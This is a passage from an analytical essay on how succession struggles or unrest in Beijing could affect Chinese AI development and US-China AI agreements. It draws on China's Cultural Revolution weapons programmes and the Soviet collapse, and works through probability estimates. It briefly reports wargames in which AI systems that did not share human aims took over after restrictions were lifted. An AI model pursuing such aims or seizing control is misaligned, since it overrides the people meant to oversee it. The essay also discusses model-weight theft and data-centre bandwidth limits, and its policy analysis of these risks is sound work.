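Preventing revolts would lower the overall risk of breakdown only modestly. If AI eliminated popular revolts, which account for 11 to 24 percent of exits in the earlier samples, and changed nothing else, the chance of breakdown over 14 years would fall from 17 to 35 percent to about 13 to 32 percent. This estimate is as rough as the earlier one for revolts. Revolts are also a larger danger to a regime whose leader already dominates his colleagues.

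A small increase in the danger from insiders could cancel the benefit of a lower risk of uprising. In Milan Svolik's count, insiders removed about six times as many dictators as popular uprisings did. If AI halved the risk of an uprising but raised the risk from insiders by a tenth, a typical dictator in that sample would be slightly less safe than before. Xi's risk from insiders is probably far below the average, so he may gain more from AI than most dictators.

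There is little reason to change the historical rates for scenarios that end before about 2030. Later scenarios could reasonably use a lower risk of revolt if they keep the risks of death and succession and explain who controls the machines. A large cut in the People's Armed Police, the force that handles riots, while spending on armed robots and drones rose would suggest that the enforcer argument was becoming relevant. Buying more cameras would not, because someone still has to act on what they record.

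## What turmoil in Beijing would do to an AI programme or agreement

A power struggle in Beijing matters to an AI scenario only if it changes what happens to models, chips or commitments. No country has gone through such a struggle while it had advanced AI. The closest evidence comes from China after 1966 and the Soviet Union in 1991, which both fell into turmoil while they had nuclear weapons.

### China's bomb and missiles in the Cultural Revolution

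China tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967, while rival Red Guard factions were fighting in its cities. The 3.3-megaton test was about half a year early. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Hui Zhang, 2024) reports that the December 1965 plan had scheduled it for the end of 1967 or the start of 1968.

The turmoil did slow the programme somewhat. Design work on a smaller trial device fell behind after the Cultural Revolution began in May 1966, and the engineers settled the final test plan only in November. They exploded the device on 28 December. Officials had chosen the basic design a few months before the turmoil began, and Yu Min, the physicist behind it, later said that this quick decision had saved the project from delay. In January 1967 the designers began to suspect that France would test first, and according to Zhang the goal of beating France eased the disputes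 that had started to divide them.

Leaders also intervened to keep the disorder out of the nuclear programme. In October 1966 China was preparing to fire a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory. Officials at the storage site in Qinghai feared that Red Guards would seize the train meant to carry the warheads, so they telephoned Premier Zhou Enlai for help. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of nuclear weapons, asked Zhou to ban posters, public denunciations and mass protests inside the nuclear complex. *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* (Kulacki, 2015) takes this account from Chinese histories to rebut a story that Red Guards had launched the missile without permission. Mao and Zhou had authorised the test. However, the state approved those histories and has an interest in portraying the programme as firmly under control.

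The protection covered the weapons much better than the people who made them. Interrogators at Plant 221, the secret town in Qinghai where China built its bombs, detained about 4,000 workers, and about 50 people were executed, beaten to death or driven to suicide, according to Wei Shijie, a retired physicist who worked there, in The Independent's *Plant 221*. In Beijing, a mob killed Yao Tongbin, a leading specialist in missile materials, in June 1968. By then the ministry that built the missiles had split into factions. One faction's pamphlet, *Behind the Scenes*, accuses the minister and his colleagues of handing power to its rivals in January 1967.

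Missile development was delayed longer than the bomb. Work on the DF-4, China's first two-stage missile, almost stopped, and its first launch failed in November 1969. Rapid progress resumed only in 1975, according to *China's space development history* (Erickson 2014). The longer-range DF-5 first flew in 1971 but did not enter service until 1981. Aircraft makers did even worse, which Erickson attributes to their lack of patrons like Nie, Zhou and the several generals who looked after missiles and satellites.

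A secret CIA estimate of September 1968, *Communist China's ICBM and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missile Programs*, judged that the Cultural Revolution had "almost certainly" held up some weapons, but that China's thin scientific and industrial base was a more basic problem. China could assemble a small team of excellent scientists more easily than it could run the many factories that a missile force needed.

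*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* credits the Central Committee and the army with protecting the nuclear programme from Mao's interference. But that protection depended so heavily on two or three men that "institutional" may be too strong a word for it. Nie himself had to leave Beijing in late 1969. If an AI programme's patron fell in the turmoil, the programme might get much less protection.

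### Warheads, scientists and secrets after the Soviet collapse

The Soviet Union had roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads when hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991. They held President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday villa in Crimea and cut his communications, including the link he would have used to authorise a nuclear strike. The coup failed after three days. In December the country broke up, and Gorbachev passed control of the nuclear arsenal to Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin.

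Arms control survived the Soviet collapse surprisingly well. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, less than three weeks before the coup. The breakup left Russia and three other countries with such weapons on their territory. Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range warheads, Kazakhstan about 1,400 and Belarus 81. All three accepted START's obligations in May 1992 and promised to give up nuclear weapons. Ukraine then bargained for two years over compensation and security. The treaty took effect in December 1994, and the last warheads outside Russia left Belarus in November 1996. Both sides completed their cuts by the deadline of December 2001.

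This was possible because warheads are large objects that inspectors and custodians can count, the military department that guarded them kept working, and Russia was an obvious heir to the Soviet Union's obligations. The United States also paid for much of the work, starting with $400 million that Congress made available in late 1991.

Nuclear material and expertise were much harder to control. In 1992 an engineer at a plant near Moscow stole about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, a little at a time, so that each theft fell within the losses the plant expected. Police caught him by chance. In 1994 American teams flew about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium out of a poorly protected factory in Kazakhstan. Scientists' pay collapsed, and in late 1992 Russian authorities stopped dozens of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. Western governments and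 Japan helped set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research.

A stable government can also break an agreement, as the Soviet biological weapons programme shows. The Soviet Union joined a treaty banning such weapons in the 1970s and then, while it was still stable, secretly expanded its programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 exposed much of the programme, and Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Turmoil therefore helped to reveal the violation, though it also increased the risk that scientists would sell what they knew.

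Both cases are limited as evidence about AI because the governments involved already owned the weapons and employed the scientists, whereas private companies build most Chinese AI. The Soviet outcome also depended on new leaders who wanted good relations with Washington, and a new leader in Beijing might not want them.

### Effects on AI development and control

Most of the effects of turmoil on AI could go in either direction.

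| Area | One possible effect | The opposite effect | What would help decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Frightened officials delay permits and chip purchases | Rivals for power compete to deliver a breakthrough | Whether the laboratories have a patron who survives |
| Security | Staff or guards take models and chips | Police seal off laboratories and stop staff leaving | Whether guards and engineers still get paid |
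| Deployment | Two leaders both give orders | Nobody dares to give one | Whether the rules name one office |
| Bargaining | A weak leader refuses concessions | A weak leader needs foreign help | Whether a deal brings him gains at home |
| Taiwan | A leader fights to look strong | A leader avoids a war he might lose | Whether he thinks others are exploiting his weakness |

China's bomb and missile programmes suggest that a small team with a clear goal can keep working through a great deal of disorder, while projects that need many suppliers fall behind. If so, turmoil would slow China's chip industry more than its work on algorithms, because a chip factory needs specialised chemicals, spare parts and steady power from hundreds of firms, while a model developer needs a few hundred good researchers and a working data centre. The damage might take a year or two to appear, because laboratories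 could keep using the chips they already had.

The comparison probably understates the risk of losing researchers. Scientists at Plant 221 could not resign and move to California, but many AI researchers could at least try. Officials who feared losing them might confiscate more passports, which would keep researchers in China but might not keep them productive.

A slower Chinese programme would not necessarily slow the race. American companies might feel safe enough to spend more time on testing, or they might see a chance to build a lead that China could never close. A scenario writer has to choose Washington's response separately from the Chinese slowdown.

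**Security of models and chips.** A stolen model is harder to deal with than stolen uranium because the thief takes a copy, so nothing is missing and nobody can fly it to safety afterwards. An unreleased model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would take up about 1.6 terabytes at one byte per parameter and fit on a portable drive.

Kokotajlo suggests in his interview with 80,000 Hours that data centres could limit how fast information can leave them, to prevent anyone from sending out a whole model over the network. At one megabit per second, copying 1.6 terabytes would take about 148 days. This is a good defence against foreign hackers but a poor one against a guard commander who changes sides, because he can walk in and remove the drives.

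The risk of model theft is smaller than it would be in the United States as long as Chinese companies publish most of their best models, since anyone can download those for free. It would grow if Beijing began keeping its most capable models secret, as it might after the laboratories merge.

Chips are easier to count than models, but some proposed agreements would require governments to track very small numbers of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that no one keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or equivalent computing power, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and typically fill two servers. A government that had lost control of a province for a month could not easily account for all its servers.

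Turmoil can leave it unclear who has the authority to deploy dangerous weapons, even if the weapons stay secure. In October 1969 China's leaders feared a Soviet attack and left Beijing. The defence minister, Lin Biao, then Mao's chosen successor, issued instructions putting the armed forces on alert, including the missile troops. Mao had apparently not approved them in advance. John Lewis and Xue Litai examine the episode in *Imagined Enemies* (2006). Frederick Teiwes and Warren Sun interpret Lin's actions more innocently, as an attempt to carry out what he took to be Mao's wishes.

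The same confusion could arise over an AI system that can attack power grids or direct drones. If one rival led the party and another held the military chairmanship, each might claim the right to use it. Requiring approval from several offices would make a rogue order less likely, but it could prevent any response to a real attack while rivals were fighting over those offices. If the software took orders from only one leader, a danger that Davidson and colleagues describe, his rivals would have a reason to seize the passwords before doing anything else.

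Foreign governments would find such a dispute hard to interpret. If a Chinese data centre suddenly shut out the American auditors that *Introducing Plan A* describes, Washington would know something was wrong, but not whether Beijing was cheating, a local commander had blocked entry or the staff had gone home.

That uncertainty is dangerous because the plan lets each side destroy the other's newest data centres. Friedman argues that such exposed sites could encourage seizure, sabotage or destruction during a false alarm. A waiting period before either side may act would reduce that danger, but it would also give a side that really was cheating more time.

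### Bargaining with a weak leader

Leaders in trouble at home have often made deals abroad. The best evidence on China comes from the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel, who studied the 23 territorial disputes China had with its neighbours after 1949. In a 2005 article and the 2008 book *Strong Borders, Secure Nation*, he found that China had offered compromises in 17 of them, often accepting less than half of the disputed land. Most of the compromises came at times of internal danger. After the Tibetan revolt of 1959 and the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, China settled with Burma, Nepal, Mongolia, Pakistan and others. More settlements followed the crisis of 1989.

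Fravel argues that the leadership needed help from its neighbours, who could refuse to shelter rebels, recognise China's control of its borderlands or increase trade. The same logic could apply to AI. A new leader facing mass unemployment and an expensive AI race might welcome a slowdown that he could present as an equal agreement with the United States. He would gain much less from inspections that exposed his military projects while generals were accusing him of weakness.

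Negotiations can also survive a leader's death. Kim Il Sung, North Korea's founder, died on 8 July 1994, the day nuclear talks with the United States opened in Geneva. The talks resumed in August, and the two governments signed an agreement in October. But Kim had spent about twenty years preparing his son to succeed him, and China has no such heir.

In a 2009 study of military alliances, Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that non-democracies were more likely to break an alliance after a new leader came to power with a different base of support. A change of leader did not have the same effect in democracies. This suggests that a successor from Xi Jinping's own network would be a smaller risk to an AI agreement than one who had defeated that network. However, an AI agreement isn't a military alliance, and recent American presidents have left several agreements their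 predecessors made, including the nuclear deal with Iran.

A change of leader has ended an agreement in the AI Futures Project's exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In one game, the countries restricted computing power for a couple of years but made little progress on safety. A new American administration then removed the restrictions, and AI systems that did not share human aims took over. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that something like this had happened roughly twice. That is too few games to estimate a probability, but they show that the problem is not unique to China.

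### Taiwan and diversionary war

A common fear is that a Chinese leader with a weak hold on power would attack Taiwan to distract the public, which political scientists call diversionary war. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so an attack would affect AI even if AI had nothing to do with the motive. Kokotajlo also says a war over Taiwan could end the openness between the United States and China and so destroy Plan A.

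Fravel doubts that unrest at home makes China more aggressive abroad. If it did, China should have been most aggressive when it was most troubled, but in those periods it more often compromised on its land borders. In a 2010 article, he also examined Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974, and found little evidence that domestic unrest had driven either decision. Alastair Iain Johnston, in a 1998 study of China's military disputes, likewise found no tendency for unrest to be followed by more conflict abroad.

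Other scholars find domestic motives in some of China's most important crises. Thomas Christensen argues in *Useful Adversaries* (1996) that Mao shelled Taiwan-held islands in 1958 partly to mobilise the public for the Great Leap Forward. The historian Yang Kuisong argues that Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island in March 1969 mainly because Mao wanted to mobilise the country at a difficult stage of the Cultural Revolution.

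These cases support the theory of diversionary war less than they seem to, because Mao dominated his colleagues in both years and was using foreign tension to push a campaign rather than to save his job. They still count against the claim that domestic politics has no effect on China's use of force.

The 1969 crisis also shows how hard such moves are to control. The clashes made Mao fear a Soviet nuclear strike. The party congress that April told the country to prepare for major nuclear wars with both superpowers, according to China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026). Less than three years later Mao received President Nixon in Beijing and struck a bargain with him, partly because he needed help against Moscow.

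Taiwan is also where Fravel's evidence on compromise fits least well. He distinguishes disputes over remote borderlands from those over land that Beijing considers part of the Chinese homeland, and China has never offered to give up its claim to Taiwan. He also warns that unrest can make Chinese leaders more sensitive to foreign pressure. They may use force to show that nobody can exploit their weakness, as he thinks they did against India in 1962. The aim would be deterrence rather than distraction, but a scenario writer would still have to plan for such a war.

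A secure leader might be more dangerous than an insecure one. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that Xi may want to take Taiwan in his lifetime, and that slower growth and an ageing population could persuade him to act while China is still strong. Neither motive depends on unrest. A successor who had just won a power struggle would have reasons to wait, since he would have more time and would not yet know his army's commanders. On balance, invasion seems a poor default assumption for scenarios involving turmoil in Beijing. A dangerous crisis is more plausible, particularly if Taiwan or the United States changed its policy while the leadership was divided.

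### A worked example for 2029 to 2040

Suppose the United States and China sign an AI agreement at the start of 2029 and want it to last until the end of 2040. Xi would be 75 at the start and 87 at the end. The chance that a contested succession brings the agreement down is the product of three probabilities:

P = P(Xi leaves office) × P(contested succession, if he leaves) × P(agreement fails, if the succession is contested)

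| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi leaves office between 2029 and 2040 | 35% | 60% | 80% |
| The succession is contested, if he leaves | 15% | 35% | 60% |
| The agreement fails, if the succession is contested | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| **All three happen** | **0.5%** | **6%** | **24%** |

Only the first row is based partly on data. The earlier mortality estimates imply that a man in Xi's position who is alive at the start of 2029 has a 33 to 55 percent chance of dying by the end of 2040, with a middle estimate of 43 percent. The chance that he leaves office is higher, because he could also retire, fall ill or be removed, but nobody can say how much higher.

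The figures in the second row are illustrative, based on both the struggles after Stalin and Mao and the largely orderly handovers of 2002 and 2012. The middle figure allows for a fair chance that Xi will still name an heir.

The figure in the third row is purely illustrative, since no AI agreement of this kind has existed. START survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, a worse shock than a contested succession, which is a reason not to put the figure near 100 percent. An AI agreement could be more fragile than START because a few months of cheating might matter more.

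The high result is about 46 times the low one. The first input accounts for a factor of 2.3, the second for 4 and the third for 5. Learning more about Xi's health would therefore narrow the range less than learning more about who would succeed him and what would keep the agreement in force.

The middle result also overstates how much risk the succession adds, because the agreement might have failed anyway. Friedman cites a 48 percent ten-year risk for Plan A. Spread evenly, that is about 12 percent over any two years, which is how long a contested succession might last. If the dispute raises that two-year risk to 30 percent, it adds 18 percentage points. The extra risk from the succession is then 0.60 × 0.35 × 0.18, or about 4 percent, and less if the agreement may have failed before Xi leaves.

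For the same reason, nobody should add the 6 percent to that 48 percent, which should already include political trouble in Beijing.

Different kinds of turmoil overlap too. An annual hazard of 1.3 percent implies about a 15 percent chance that party rule ends during these 12 years. If half of such breakdowns destroyed the agreement, they would add about 7 percent to the 6 percent from contested successions, for a total of 13 percent. But some breakdowns would begin as contested successions, so this total counts them twice. If that overlap were 2 percentage points, the chance that either destroyed the agreement would be 11 percent. A writer who also added separate risks for a coup, a wave of protests and a war over Taiwan could easily count the same crisis five times.

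### The same calculation to 2028

The result is very different for a story that ends in 2028. The chance that Xi dies by then is about 3 to 6 percent, so reasonable inputs for the chance that he leaves office by any route might be 3, 6 and 10 percent. With the other two rows unchanged, the results are 0.05, 0.6 and 3 percent.

The middle estimate for the period before 2029 is about a tenth of the one for 2029 to 2040. Sudden death would leave less time to arrange a succession, which might justify assuming a higher chance that an exit leads to a contested succession. But even if every exit before 2029 did, the middle estimate would be only 1.8 percent.

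### When the branch deserves a place

A low probability doesn't settle the matter, because preparing for a branch may be cheap. Let *p* be the chance that turmoil wrecks the plan, *S* the damage that preparation would prevent if that happened, and *c* the cost of preparing. Preparation is worthwhile if *p* × *S* is greater than *c*, or:

*p* > *c* / *S*

Suppose that adding succession terms to an agreement takes one unit of effort and would prevent 30 units of damage if the branch occurred. The branch is then worth preparing for if its probability is above 3.3 percent. The middle estimate for 2029 to 2040 is well above that threshold, while even the high estimate for 2028 is slightly below it.

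A writer will seldom have numbers for *c* and *S*, but can instead ask how long the story runs, how much the recommended decision depends on promises from Beijing, and whether the branch would change that decision. A long story alone does not justify including the branch if the recommended decision would be the same whoever ruled China.

| Scenario or proposal | Length | Dependence on Beijing's promises | Would the branch change the decision? | Treatment |
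|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's futures for 2028 | About 2 years | Low, since the advice concerns American policy | Probably not | Leave it out, but state the assumption |
| *AI 2027* | About 4 years | High once treaty talks begin | Perhaps, on whether to race | A short variant |
| *AI 2040*, Plan A | 14 years | Very high | Yes, on the terms and perhaps the choice of plan | A full branch |
| The halt proposed by Scher and colleagues | Possibly decades | Very high | Yes, on who enforces it and how | Several changes of leader in the main story |

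Scher and colleagues propose a halt to dangerous AI research under a council that the United States and China would initially run. If the halt lasted thirty years, China would almost certainly have a leader other than Xi by the end.

Kokotajlo's recommendation depends partly on how long an agreement would last. He told 80,000 Hours that if agreements could reliably last for decades, that would be a strong argument for something closer to a complete shutdown. If a ten-year slowdown required America simply to trust the Communist Party, he would want a faster plan. A writer who holds Chinese politics constant is therefore assuming part of the answer to the question the scenario is meant to examine.

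### The case against adding it

The best argument against adding branches to a scenario is that each one makes it harder to understand and use. A minister may remember the warning from one vivid story but forget them all after reading twelve. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* accepts that either-or outcomes make planning easier, but suggests that policymakers can still allow for the possibilities in between by assigning them probabilities. This is a sensible compromise here, since a paragraph with a rough probability adds much less complexity than a whole new storyline.

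Scenario branches about an opponent's troubles also encourage wishful thinking. Some American officials who supported the 1994 agreement with North Korea reportedly expected the regime to collapse before the United States and its partners had to deliver the promised nuclear reactors. The regime was still in power when the agreement broke down in 2002, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A planner who expects the Communist Party to fall might likewise offer terms he does not intend to honour, or refuse a good agreement because he hopes a better government will take over.

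That danger is real, but it applies mainly to scenarios in which the party collapses. In a contested succession, the party stays in power and Washington gets no easy victory. Planners would have to ask who in Beijing would answer the telephone, and whether inspectors would keep their access while nobody was clearly in charge.

RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* points out that American policymakers could often see the trends behind major shocks but failed to plan for the hardest outcomes. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, for example, upset the Biden administration's hope of a stable relationship with Moscow.

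A useful safeguard is to write the same branch for the United States. Any of the three US presidential elections between 2029 and 2040 could produce a president who wants to leave the agreement. Terms that protect the agreement from a new leader in Washington, such as a long notice period and inspections that continue during a dispute, would also help if the trouble began in Beijing.
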